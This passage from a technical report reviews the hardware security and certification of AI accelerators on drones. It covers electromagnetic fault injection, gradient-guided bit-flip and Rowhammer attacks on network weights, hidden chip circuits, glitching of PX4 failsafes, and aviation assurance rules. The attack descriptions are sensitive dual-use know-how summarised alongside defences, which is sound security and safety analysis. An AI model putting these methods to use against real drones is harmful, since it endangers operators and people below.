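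The team then aimed pulses at the chip while the update checker copied a fake update filled with one repeated byte. After many attempts, the checker crashed. In the crash record, four of the processor's registers held the repeated byte, although the instruction at that point should have loaded only two. Gonzalez concludes that the pulse most likely flipped two bits of the instruction, turning it into one that loads four registers.

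Putting chosen data where it does not belong is a common first step towards running code. IOActive did not go on to design data that the processor would execute. It also started the checker by hand under a debugger and used the program's text output to time the pulses. Gonzalez lists a real update, a more reliable timing signal and a drone without known flaws as future work. The paper's summary nevertheless says the team showed it is "feasible to compromise the targeted device", which goes further than the crash the team recorded.

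Some press accounts claimed even more. IOActive's drone was a bare circuit board that could not fly, and IOActive installed no malware on it. Yet Latest Hacking News' *Researchers Devise New EMFI Attack Leading To Drone Takeover* (2023) describes an attack that gives complete control of the drone, which a reader could easily picture as a takeover in flight. Tech Newsday's *IOActive says drones vulnerable to electromagnetic fault injection attacks* (2023) reports that the drone did not crash and that the researchers put malware into its firmware. SecurityWeek was more careful and called the results initial.

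Gonzalez recommends defences in hardware and software. Hardware defences work better, but a chip maker has to plan them early. Software can repeat an important check. If a pulse defeats one check once in 200 attempts, it should defeat two independent checks about once in 40,000. An attacker making three attempts a second would still succeed in less than four hours on average. Bittner and colleagues also cite research in which several glitches in a row defeated a common microcontroller's start-up code.

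Glitch detectors, such as the voltage and clock monitors in the Orin NX, may miss an electromagnetic pulse because it affects only a small part of the chip. Detectors also usually respond by resetting the chip. That is a good response when a thief is attacking the chip on a workbench, but in flight a surge in motor current could also cause a voltage dip, and an oversensitive detector would then restart the companion computer even though there was no attack.

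### Choosing which weights to damage

An attacker can also leave the software alone and change the network's weights in memory. Most random flips have little effect on a network, but an attacker with a copy of it can calculate which ones do the most harm. For a small change Δ*w* in one weight, the network's error changes by approximately

*g* × Δ*w*

where *g* is the gradient, which measures how strongly the error depends on that weight. Training calculates the same gradients in order to reduce the error.

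In the earlier example of 8-bit weights, flipping the top bit changes a weight by 1.28. If *g* is 2 for one weight and 0.001 for another, this flip raises the error by about 2.56 for the first weight and 0.001 for the second. The formula is only approximate for such a large change, so the attacker tries the most promising flips on real images, keeps the most harmful one and repeats the search.

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 13 of the 93 million bits in an image classifier and reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among its 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered the accuracy by less than 1%. The researchers changed the bits in software, so the experiment showed which bits an attacker would want to flip but not how an attacker could flip them.

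Rahaman, Paria and colleagues note in *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses* that a few changes can make a network give a wrong answer the attacker has chosen, rather than fail completely. Such an attack can be harder to notice, because a drone whose network misses only one kind of obstacle could pass an ordinary test flight.

### Flipping bits by reading memory

An attacker with physical access to the board can flip bits in memory with electromagnetic pulses or a laser, or change data on the lines between memory and processor, as Lee and colleagues describe. Rowhammer also flips bits in memory, but it requires only a program running on the same computer.

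Main memory stores bits as electric charges in rows of cells. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows. The memory refreshes every row many times a second, which normally restores the charges before a bit changes. But if a program reads the same rows often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. The program never writes to that bit, so the usual limits on which data a program can change don't prevent the flip.

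Low-power memory, the type in phones and Jetson modules, is vulnerable to Rowhammer in principle. The *Drammer* attack (van der Veen, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2016) used Rowhammer to take full control of several Android phones from an ordinary app. *Revisiting RowHammer* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tested 1,580 memory chips with refresh and other protections switched off. The most sensitive were low-power LPDDR4 chips, where a bit flipped after 4,800 reads of each of the two neighbouring rows.

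Rowhammer attacks reached GPUs in 2025, when Lin, Qu and Saileshwar's *GPUHammer* flipped bits in the graphics memory of an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card from a program that shared the GPU with its victim. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single 16-bit weight cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error correction, which can slow neural networks by up to 10%. In 2026, the attacks *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* corrupted the tables an NVIDIA GPU uses to locate its data, which gave the attacker access to the host computer's memory.

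These GPU attacks targeted graphics memory. The Orin NX uses LPDDR5, a newer type of low-power memory than those in the phone attack and the LPDDR4 tests. It lacks the error correction that NVIDIA recommended for the A6000. None of these experiments attacked a neural network on a Jetson or a drone, so the risk there is plausible but has not been measured.

Refreshing memory more often is a weak defence. At about 60 nanoseconds per read, the 9,600 reads that flipped a bit in the most vulnerable LPDDR4 chip take about 0.6 milliseconds. Such memory normally refreshes each row every 32 milliseconds, so it would need to refresh more than 50 times as often, leaving little time for useful work. Newer memory is designed to detect heavily used rows and refresh only their neighbours, but researchers have defeated several such designs by spreading their reads over many rows.

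A limit on each program's memory traffic, like MemGuard's, would also have to be impractically strict. A program kept below 9,600 reads in 32 milliseconds, at 64 bytes per read, could read only 19 megabytes a second. The racing drone's small camera images alone would use 13 megabytes a second if they have three colour channels and arrive 30 times a second.

Memory encryption makes precise attacks harder. In a common form, the chip encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and flipping one bit of the encrypted data scrambles all 16 bytes when the chip decrypts them. If each weight is 8 bits, an attacker who tries to change one bit randomizes 16 weights. This may still damage the network, but the attacker can't plan the result.

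The periodic weight check that finds lasting radiation errors can also find bit flips caused by an attacker. Hashing the weights of a 10-megabyte model every second would take about 1% of one processor core's time. A drone flying at 10 m/s could still travel 10 metres on bad weights before the next check. The hash must be cryptographic, because an attacker can defeat a simple sum by flipping one bit from 0 to 1 and another of the same place value from 1 to 0. An attacker who has already taken over the operating system can switch the check off.

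### Circuits hidden in the chip

None of these defences is reliable if someone has tampered with the processor itself. In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues added a malicious circuit to a simple processor and had a factory make the chip. The circuit, which can be as small as a single logic gate, collects a little charge each time a rare event occurs. If enough of these events happen in quick succession, it flips a bit that gives the attacker's program full privileges. The charge leaks away during normal use, so ordinary tests don't trigger the circuit.

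Inspectors can look for such changes by removing a chip's layers and photographing them. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, compared images of four chips with design files in which they had made 40 changes. They found 37, and the three they missed were all in the chip with the smallest transistors. An Orin's transistors are much smaller still. The method also destroys the chip and requires the design files.

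Chip designers can search for hidden circuits before manufacture. In *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues describe a neural network that does this, but they warn that checks at this stage work poorly on very large designs. Buyers can seldom tell what a manufacturer has checked. Islam and colleagues found little public information about the security testing of the CV52S, a vision chip from Ambarella, which also supplied the Mavic Pro's video chip.

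Confirmed cases of malicious hardware outside the laboratory are extremely rare. The best-known allegation, from Bloomberg in 2018, was that someone had added tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards. The companies involved denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Rules on where drone components come from address this risk, but most attackers would need far fewer resources to exploit a known firmware flaw.

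Rahaman and colleagues suggest monitoring an accelerator's performance counters, which record how it executes a network, for unusual patterns. This adds little work and might reveal a circuit that slows the chip or drains the battery. But a changed weight may barely alter the pattern, much as the false bird detections in the proton test did not show up in the timing or power readings.

### Keeping the flight controller separate

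If an attacker takes over the companion computer, a separate flight controller can still keep the aircraft level and make an emergency landing. Technology Innovation Institute's *As Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Get Smarter, Can You Trust the Flight Controller?* recommends this separation, and secure boot and signed updates for the flight controller. The separation also lets the maker update the vision software often without touching the code that keeps the drone in the air. The Abu Dhabi institute develops such a flight controller, and its article contains no test results.

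Separating the flight controller from the companion computer helps only if the controller limits what the companion computer can make it do. The controller should enforce its own limits on speed, height and flight area, and reject new firmware that arrives over the connecting cable without a valid signature. An attacker could still cause a crash within those limits, though halving the top speed cuts the energy of a collision at that speed to a quarter.

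The flight controller is also open to physical attack. In *Glitch in the Sky*, Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026; not the MAVFI team) used voltage glitches to attack the PX4 autopilot's failsafe code, which decides what to do when the radio link fails or the battery runs low. The code ran on an STM32F407 development board, whose chip is an older relative of the one that flies the racing drone. In a software simulation of the emergency-battery case, 1,363 of 26,976 faults (about 5%) changed the failsafe's response in a way an attacker could use. On the real chip, the most common result of a successful glitch was that the failsafe chose no action.

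To test the effect in flight, the researchers forced the same result in a flight simulator. When the simulated drone lost its radio link or its battery ran critically low, it hovered instead of flying home. It landed once the battery reached the emergency level. An attacker who blocked both the radio link and the return flight might therefore wait for the drone to land and then collect it.

In the attack that Hsiao and colleagues imagine, someone must hide a small glitching circuit inside the flight controller before the customer receives it. They did not build such a circuit, and in their bench test the program under attack sent the glitching equipment a signal to time the glitch. A hidden circuit would have to time the glitch without that signal, to within a fraction of a microsecond.

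## Can an AI accelerator be certified for flight?

Before a regulator certifies an aircraft, the maker has to show that its electronics will work when nobody is attacking them. Regulators approve whole aircraft or pieces of equipment, not individual chips, but the maker still needs evidence about each important chip. Commercial GPUs are among the hardest accelerators to gather this evidence for, because their manufacturers keep so much of the design secret. Most small drones fly without certification, though some larger ones need it. The evidence below comes from official guidance, engineers' accounts of trying to follow it, and models on paper, not from drones in flight.

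### Severity sets the amount of evidence

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes the usual certification process. Engineers first list how each system could fail and rate the severity of each failure from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", following the safety assessment standard ARP4761A. Other standards then cover the design of the system (ARP4754B), its software (DO-178C) and its complex electronics (DO-254).

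The rating sets a limit on how often the failure may happen and a development assurance level, which determines how much evidence the maker must produce. These are the customary values for large passenger aircraft:

| Severity | Assurance level | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 |
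| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 |
| No safety effect | E | No limit |

The example fleet flies 10 million hours a year, so at these limits it would have one hazardous failure a year and one catastrophic failure a century.

The probability limit covers random failures, such as a cracked solder joint, which engineers can count and predict. A design error is present in every copy of a chip and may do nothing until a rare combination of inputs triggers it. The limit doesn't work for these errors because engineers can't calculate the probability of an error they haven't found. Regulators therefore look at how carefully the developers worked, and the assurance level sets how careful they must be.

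The level depends on how the aircraft uses the network's output. Luettig and colleagues studied a small neural network that identifies which lights are plugged into an aircraft's computers. The network needs only level D for cabin lighting, but level A for emergency lighting.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) rates the failures of a network that uses cameras to detect other aircraft. The report is a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing such a system.

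| Failure | System advises a pilot | System flies the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Stops working and reports it, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| Stops working and reports it, aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| Stops working without reporting it, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Stops working without reporting it, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

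Whether the system reports a failure matters almost as much as the failure itself, because a pilot or another system can take over only if alerted. A companion computer that crashes is easier to certify than one that gives wrong answers without warning. These ratings are for aircraft with people on board, and the same failure on a drone over empty fields would be less severe.

### What regulators expect of a chip

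Under DO-254, which dates from 2000, developers write down what a chip must do, trace each part of the design back to those requirements, test the result and control every later change. Chips have become far more complex since then, so EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) jointly wrote additional guidance. EASA published its version as *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), and the FAA published its own as *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), or AC 20-152A. Neither is compulsory, but a maker who takes another route has to convince the regulator that it is just as good. The guidance applies to levels A to C, and makers don't have to use it for level D.

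Developers of a custom chip, a category that includes circuits loaded into an FPGA, can examine the whole design. They must show that the circuit meets its timing requirements at every permitted temperature and supply voltage, and despite small manufacturing differences between chips. At levels A and B, they must also define what the circuit does under abnormal conditions, and someone independent must check the requirements.

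For a COTS device, whose design the buyer usually cannot see, the guidance focuses on whether the buyer understands the chip well enough to use it safely. It classifies any device with several processing elements as complex, and lists multicore processors and graphics processing as examples. Every Jetson module is built around such a device. The FAA accepts that testing every possible configuration of these chips is impractical.

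Both documents leave out single-event effects, the aviation term for soft errors and other effects of a particle strike. EASA usually handles them in a certification review item, a document that settles one technical question for one project. It publishes further guidance in memorandum CM-AS-004. Under the FAA's circular, the maker can describe its approach to radiation in the plan it submits for the rest of the hardware.

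Radiation can matter for a level B function even near the ground. The most error-prone network in the neutron tests of Google's Coral accelerator would have 1.8 errors per 10 million hours at sea level, almost twice the limit for a hazardous failure. At 12 kilometres, its error rate would be about 800 times the limit. A maker could argue that most of these errors are harmless, but would have to prove it for its own network.

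EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), known as AC 20-193, cover processors with more than one active core. The maker must find every way one program can delay another, such as through a shared cache, and show that its countermeasures work. It must also show that the programs together never need more memory traffic than the chip can deliver. At level C, the maker can skip the search for interference if the safety assessment doesn't require strict separation between programs, but this restricts how it may test the software.

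AC 20-193 assumes that each program stays on the core where it started. A maker has to justify anything that changes while the chip is running, such as the automatic clock reductions that slow a hot Jetson. AC 20-193 makes an exception for a graphics processor controlled by a CPU core if an ordinary aircraft databus is the only link between them. On the plainest reading, this exception doesn't cover the Jetson modules, because their CPU and GPU share memory.

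### Why a commercial GPU fits badly

Daedalean went through AMC 20-152A and a draft of AMC 20-193 to see whether its aircraft detector could run on a GPU. The analysis dates from May 2021. According to EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), a web page about the project, it stayed out of the first public report for confidentiality reasons and appeared in January 2024. The table gives the main conflicts with the guidance on COTS devices:

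| What the maker of the aircraft must do | What Daedalean found |
|---|---|
| Obtain manuals, lists of known faults and notices of changes | GPU companies treat most of this as secret |
| At levels A and B, consider whether the design is mature | New designs replace old ones after a few years |
| Prove reliability if the chip works outside its specified limits | GPUs may behave unpredictably at extreme temperatures |
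| Account for built-in code that the chip's manufacturer has not tested with the chip | One AMD family needs about 650 kilobytes of such code, with undisclosed contents |
| Verify the chip's intended use, including its connection to software | The connection is too poorly documented |

Daedalean signed confidentiality agreements with GPU vendors but still did not receive enough information. Its engineers also figured out how one open-source driver worked and partly adapted it, but could not finish. They don't expect this to improve soon, because aviation buys too few chips to give vendors a reason to change.

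Timing is harder still, because two GPUs with the same name may take different times to run the same program. GPU manufacturers switch off faulty regions of the silicon so they can sell more of the chips they make. These regions can differ from one copy to the next, which changes the paths data takes through the chip. A timing test on one copy is therefore weak evidence about another.

The software is another source of uncertainty. Neural-network software often contains many versions of the same operation and times them at start-up to pick the fastest, so the drone could fly with different code from the code that was tested. A developer can make that choice permanently before certification, but Cima and colleagues warn that people are unlikely to be able to review the resulting code. On NVIDIA hardware, the final step that turns a program into GPU instructions is also closed-source, so nobody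 outside the company can fully trace the instructions back to the source code.

Daedalean wrote the analysis to explain why it preferred FPGAs, so the comparison isn't neutral. Its failure to get the documents is first-hand evidence, but some of its other statements are only beliefs about why vendors behave as they do. Its example of built-in code comes from a desktop GPU. A Jetson module is a better candidate because NVIDIA makes it for embedded products and publishes its temperature limits, but its scheduling is just as secret.

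The analysis also contains points in the GPU's favour. Groups of GPU threads run the same instructions almost in step, so their timing is easier to predict than that of CPU cores running unrelated programs. A drone's neural network also uses few GPU programs, so engineers can measure each one thoroughly. Daedalean concludes that meeting AMC 20-193 with a GPU is "not infeasible, but it's a hard problem to solve".

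### Finding where delays can arise

Part of that problem is finding every point where the GPU can delay something else. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (Lesage, Boniol and colleagues, 2024), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, offers a way to do this with a model of the chip. The model contains initiators, which send requests for data; targets, such as memory, which respond to them; and the connections in between. Two programs can interfere wherever the paths of their requests meet.

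They applied the method to the Jetson AGX Xavier, the generation before the Orin. Its GPU has 512 cores in eight groups, and a hidden scheduler assigns threads to cores, so the model treats the whole GPU as one initiator. This is valid only if one application uses the GPU at a time, so a drone with separate programs for navigation and obstacle detection would have to run their networks in turn. Giving each program its own group of cores would be faster, but it relies on features that NVIDIA does not document.

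Neural processing units (NPUs) differ in how much their makers publish about them. The manual for one NXP chip contains little about its NPU beyond a high-level diagram, and the software may run some operations on the CPU instead, so the aircraft maker can't say in advance which processor will run each operation. NVIDIA, by contrast, has published the circuit design and software of its NVDLA accelerator. Its simpler versions have no core that runs software, so the multicore guidance may not apply to them, but they can still delay the CPU if they share memory with it.

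The model shows where delays can arise but not how long they can last. Suppose a memory controller lets at most 16 GPU requests go ahead of each CPU request, and each GPU request takes 10 nanoseconds. A CPU program that makes a million requests can then be delayed by at most 160 milliseconds. If the chip maker does not disclose the limit of 16, engineers cannot calculate this maximum and have only the longest delay observed in testing. They could assume a high limit to be safe, but 160 milliseconds would already be a serious delay for an obstacle detector, and allowing for a longer one could force the drone to fly very slowly.

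### Evidence from the chip maker

A chip maker can fill some of these gaps without publishing its design. CoreAVI's *Flying into the Future with Safety Critical AI Capabilities* (2023), a vendor presentation, includes Intel's pitch for an "Airworthiness Evidence Package". Intel says the package contains reliability data, descriptions of its development process, analyses of how the chip can fail, and a guide to AMC 20-193. Subscribers also get information about known faults and automatic notices of changes. These are nearly the same items that Daedalean could not get from GPU vendors.

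The package covers an 11th-generation Core processor with a GPU on the same chip. Intel offers a version that doesn't slow down when hot, which removes one source of unpredictable timing but leaves the aircraft maker responsible for keeping it cool. Some versions can also limit how much cache and memory traffic each program uses.

These are sales claims, and the presentation names no aircraft that a regulator approved based on the package. It is also unclear whether the failure analyses cover the graphics unit as thoroughly as the CPU cores. Intel's small print makes the customer responsible for the safety of the whole system. Still, a similar package for the Orin would probably help a drone maker more than any amount of testing from outside.

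### FPGAs and custom accelerators

An alternative is to avoid secret designs as far as possible. In a short survey, *Navigating Airworthiness Concerns with Deploying AI/ML Applications*, Carter, Scales and colleagues (2024) argue that GPUs worsen the problems regulators already have with multicore processors, and suggest choosing FPGAs or other hardware that is easier to certify. Cima and colleagues reach the same view. An FPGA developer can decide exactly when each number moves and where it goes, and can show a regulator the circuit description.

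An FPGA can be powerful enough for some of this work. When Daedalean wrote its analysis, its networks needed 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations a second per camera, and the company expected its needs to grow. An Orin NX peaks at 78 trillion for dense networks.

The extra control takes extra work, because the developers have to design and verify the accelerator and usually also a compiler that translates the neural network into its instructions. A mistake in this compiler could change the network after its accuracy tests. Developers can catch such mistakes by running thousands of images through both the original network and the finished chip and comparing the results. With integer arithmetic, the results should match exactly.

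Buying a ready-made accelerator design saves effort only if the seller provides enough information. AC 20-152A distinguishes designs delivered as readable or encrypted circuit code from those delivered as a finished layout. Readable code is much easier to check, but the maker still has to assess the seller's testing and add its own where the seller's falls short.

The FPGA is also a COTS device. Many FPGAs, including the Zynq chips in some drone computers, have ordinary processor cores and memory controllers built into the silicon. The rules for complex COTS devices still apply to those parts, and the multicore rules may too. Lesage and colleagues point out that on the Zynq-7000, traffic on one connection from the programmable part can push the CPU's data out of its cache and slow the CPU down. Another connection avoids this by going straight to main memory, but its traffic can still compete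 with the CPU's there.

Radiation can flip an FPGA's configuration bits, which also counts against FPGAs in the assessment that AC 20-152A leaves out. A fully custom chip doesn't have this weakness and can be more efficient, but few drone makers could afford one.

### Code with a predictable running time

Small networks may not need an accelerator. A neural network normally does the same calculations for every image, so a code generator can turn it into a plain program in which each loop runs a fixed number of times. The program reserves all its memory before take-off, and no scheduler rearranges the work. On a simple processor with known instruction times, engineers can calculate a worst-case execution time instead of relying on the longest time measured in tests. They can also trace each part of the code to a layer of the network. DO-178C requires some form of this tracing for all flight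 software.

Lesage and colleagues cite a 2024 project of this kind by a team that includes two of them. The project is a library that multiplies matrices using a CPU's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once. Making matrix multiplication predictable is a large part of the task.

The drawback is speed. A layer that applies 64 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels and 32 channels deep, at 48 by 48 positions needs 64 × 3 × 3 × 32 × 48 × 48, or about 42 million, multiplications. A microcontroller that runs at 480 MHz and completes one multiplication per clock cycle would take 88 milliseconds for this layer alone. This approach would suit the racing drone's tiny motor network very well, but not an obstacle detector with dozens of layers.

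Cima and colleagues write that CPUs with the evidence AMC 20-152A requires are available but too slow for networks that process images. They recommend using these CPUs for the conventional steps that follow the network, such as tracking an object from one image to the next. This way a designer can keep the hard-to-certify part small, which helps whichever accelerator runs the network.

### Has anyone done it?

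As of late 2026, there appears to be no well-documented case of a regulator certifying a neural network for a safety-critical task in flight, and so no approved accelerator for a drone maker to copy. In November 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. Researchers had also mostly avoided the most dangerous tasks, since only three of the applications in the group's review of 70 papers could fail in a way rated hazardous.

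In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was moving toward separate requirements for different uses of AI. Developers were in Cologne, where the agency is based, demonstrating systems for the cockpit, for safety and for certification work. A demonstration needs much less evidence than an approval. Vendors often call a product "certifiable", which only means that they expect a customer can get it certified.

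### Certifying an obstacle detector directly

Suppose a company builds a large delivery drone that uses a neural network on a GPU to detect obstacles, and the safety assessment rates a missed obstacle as hazardous. The detector must then meet level B and miss an obstacle at most once in 10 million flight hours.

To certify the detector directly, the company would need lists of the GPU's known faults and an upper bound on the GPU's delays. It would have to show that the chip's unused functions, such as video output, cannot disturb the ones in use. It would also need evidence for the driver and the GPU libraries, which it did not write. A Jetson customer is unlikely to obtain all of this today.

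Perfect hardware would not be enough, because the network can still miss obstacles. Suppose the drone meets one obstacle an hour that it must avoid, and the network misses one in 1,000. The drone would then fail about once in 1,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the allowed rate of one failure in 10 million hours. The miss rate is invented for this example, but proving that a network misses only one obstacle in 10 million would take an enormous set of test images.

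A network that misses an obstacle in one image may well miss it in the next, because successive images look almost the same. Cima and colleagues warn that errors can persist from image to image when the network sees something its training barely covered. A network that misses an obstacle in one image out of ten would therefore probably miss it in ten images in a row more often than once in 10 billion times, which would be the rate if the misses were independent. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes such an error, in which a Daedalean network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The mistake came from the training images, which showed a helicopter with a similar triangular shape below the rotor, so a certified chip would have calculated the same wrong answer every time.

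### Adding a simple monitor

The company could instead accept that the detector will sometimes fail and add a monitor that stops the drone in time, an approach called run-time assurance. Cima and colleagues describe a version from the 2017 standard ASTM F3269, which has a monitor, a switch and a simple recovery function. All three need strong evidence, but the complex function they guard needs much less. AC 20-193 includes a similar approach, called a safety net, for parts of a system that engineers assume will misbehave.

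On the delivery drone, the monitor could be a microcontroller with its own radar, and the recovery function would be to brake and hover. If the monitor and detector are independent, aviation's usual rules for assigning assurance levels for a hazardous failure allow the monitor to be at level B and the detector as low as level D. With the detector at level D, AC 20-152A and AC 20-193 would no longer apply to the GPU.

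A watchdog timer would not be enough, because it does not detect wrong outputs that arrive on time. The monitor has to detect the danger by measuring the distance to whatever is ahead.

The monitor must also detect obstacles early enough for the drone to stop. At 7.8 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the drone travels 0.8 metres before it reacts and another 6.1 while braking, so the monitor must detect every relevant obstacle from at least 6.9 metres away. If its radar, the simplest sensor on the aircraft, reliably detects them only from 5 metres, the drone has to slow down to 6.6 m/s, even if the GPU's camera can detect them from further away.

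The monitor must also keep false alarms rare. At 50 checks a second, it makes 180,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm per million checks would stop the drone needlessly about every five and a half hours.

Cima and colleagues are sceptical of this approach. They argue that recognising a dangerous situation can be as hard as the original task, and that a safe fallback may not exist. They also note that even a perfect monitor would not make the detector work, and that switching between systems can create new hazards. They conclude that such a monitor should not lower the assurance level of the neural network, though they allow for future work on giving it some credit. At the time, EASA did not accept the ASTM standard as a means of compliance.

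Their objections are strongest for the system they were building. A distant helicopter can occupy a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image, and no simple sensor of similar weight and power could be relied on to find it. An aeroplane also can't stop in mid-air. Run-time assurance is a good option for a multirotor approaching a wall, which is a much easier case because a radar can measure the distance and the drone can hover. The same drone could not use this monitor to avoid fast aircraft, which may hit it while it hovers.

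It also moves some of the burden to the flight controller, which carries out the braking, so its hardware and software need level B evidence too. An open-source autopilot such as PX4 does not come with that evidence. Producing it would take a lot of work but would be realistic, because the code and the microcontroller are far simpler than a GPU and its driver.

### When the monitor fails with the detector

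The calculation for the monitor depends on independence. If the detector fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one of those failures in 10,000, both fail together once in 10 million hours:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

This just meets the limit. Suppose the company then saves weight by removing the radar and letting the monitor use the detector's camera. Once in 100,000 hours, something such as glare or a dirty lens hides an obstacle from the camera without making the image look faulty. The detector and the monitor then both miss it. The combined failure rate rises to about one in 100,000 hours, 100 times the limit, and improving the monitor's software cannot lower it.

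The geometric supervisor on the forest drone had this weakness because it shared its depth images with the neural networks. Cima and colleagues describe a better arrangement on an aircraft that taxied with the help of a neural network. Regardless of the camera images, its monitor could stop the aircraft if GPS and motion sensors showed it had strayed too far from the centre line.

If the detector and the monitor share a power supply and it fails completely, both shut down, and the monitor can't command the drone to brake. The designer can solve this by making the flight controller brake whenever the monitor's regular signal stops. This works only if the flight controller has a separate supply, because if all three share one, its failure also shuts down the flight controller and the drone falls.

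A brief voltage dip from a motor surge or an attacker's glitch is harder to handle, because the monitor may keep sending its signal while calculating a wrong distance. AC 20-152A requires the maker to look for such common causes and report them to the safety assessment. The delivery drone therefore needs a separate voltage regulator for the monitor, a circuit that resets the monitor when the voltage drops too low, and a flight controller that brakes when the monitor resets.

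## What do current rules require of a drone's onboard computer?

Most small drones can legally fly with uncertified processors. The rules instead limit the drone's weight and where it may fly, so that a failure is unlikely to hurt anyone. Regulators start examining the design when a drone flies beyond its pilot's sight over populated areas, and they treat it much like a crewed aircraft when it carries people. Laws and draft standards describe what a maker has to do, but there is little evidence of how much safer they make the onboard computer.

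### Risk categories in Europe and the United States

The European Union sorts drone flights into three categories. The open category is for drones under 25 kilograms that stay within the pilot's sight and below 120 metres. The pilot needs no permission for each flight, and the maker of a new drone declares that it meets the requirements for its weight class. Some classes require a radio link protected against unauthorised commands, but none has requirements for the processor's design or for error correction in its memory. The drone may use a neural network to avoid trees, but the pilot must still be able to intervene.

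The specific category covers flights that exceed one of these limits, such as deliveries beyond the pilot's sight. The operator assesses the risk and asks the national authority for permission. The usual method, SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), gives each operation one of six levels. Its latest version links each level to how often the operator may lose control of the drone, from once in 10 flight hours at level I to once in a million at level VI. EASA normally has to verify the drone's design at level IV. At levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate, the design approval that airliners also need.

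The certified category covers drones that carry people, large drones that fly over crowds, and some that carry dangerous goods. Makers of these drones face all the difficulties of certifying a commercial GPU.

US rules are similar for the lowest-risk flights. eCFR's *Part 107 Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* lets a drone under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) fly within sight and below 400 feet without an airworthiness certificate. The maker can qualify it to fly over people by showing that an impact would injure a person no more severely than a rigid object delivering 15 joules, or 34 joules with tighter limits on where it flies.

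A one-kilogram drone gains 15 joules by falling 1.5 metres, although it passes on only part of that energy if it crumples. Many drones therefore need a parachute. In *Accepted Means of Compliance for Small Unmanned (sUA) Aircraft*, the FAA announces that it has accepted a method from AVSS, a parachute maker. A parachute protects people whichever chip fails, as long as it can open without that chip.

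Some US drones go through certification. The FAA writes airworthiness criteria for each model, such as those published in the Federal Register (2022) for the Wingcopter 198 delivery drone. These criteria rely heavily on flight tests. In 2022, Matternet's M2 became the first delivery drone to complete this process, after about four years.

### Flight hours instead of chip documents

Flight tests can replace some of the documents that chip makers keep secret, because they exercise the processor, driver and scheduler together. If failures happen at random at a rate *λ*, the probability of flying *T* hours without one is

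*e*^(−*λT*)

The chance of flying *T* hours without a failure falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3. A maker who wants 95% confidence that a drone fails less than once in 1,000 hours therefore has to fly 3,000 hours without a failure. Showing less than one failure in 10,000 hours, the limit at SORA's level IV, takes 30,000 hours. The limit for a hazardous failure on a large aircraft is one in 10 million hours, which would take 30 million hours to show, or three years of flying by the whole example fleet. Testing can therefore replace knowledge of the chip only at low and medium risk.

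At those levels, radiation hardly matters. Even if every error in the most error-prone Coral network brought down the drone, errors at sea level would account for less than 0.2% of the losses allowed at level IV and 18% of those allowed at level VI.

The calculation holds only for the tested hardware and software in similar conditions. It also does not account for attacks. A drone with a flaw in its secure boot can fly 30,000 hours without a failure, because the flaw does no harm until someone exploits it.

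### What Part 108 would change

US operators currently need an individual waiver to fly a small drone beyond the pilot's sight. On August 7, 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace most of these waivers. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final version since July 10, 2026. The FAA missed Congress's December 7 deadline, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The details below come from the 2025 proposal, and the final rule may differ.

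Part 108 would cover far heavier aircraft than Part 107. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), these aircraft could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (599 kilograms) and fly at up to 87 knots (45 m/s). A drone at both limits would have about 600 kilojoules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as a 1.5-tonne car at 100 kilometres an hour.

Operators would need a permit or, for riskier work, a certificate approving the operating company. A package-delivery permit would allow up to 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each, but would exclude the two most densely populated of five kinds of area. The heaviest drones could fly under a permit only over the least populated areas. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the aircraft would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate in either case.

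Industry bodies would write standards for design and testing, and the FAA would decide which ones to accept. The drone maker would then test its drone against those standards and submit a declaration of compliance. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes the declaration as something the maker receives, but the FAA and DLA Piper both say the maker is responsible for showing compliance.

Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) lists software and hardware reliability among the subjects a design must address. The effect on companion computers depends on the standards. A drone maker could use almost any Jetson module if the standards accept flight tests of the whole drone, but would face the same secrecy Daedalean did if they require evidence about the chip's design. In both cases, the drone maker, not NVIDIA, would make the declaration, and would have to vouch for the chip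 without seeing its design.

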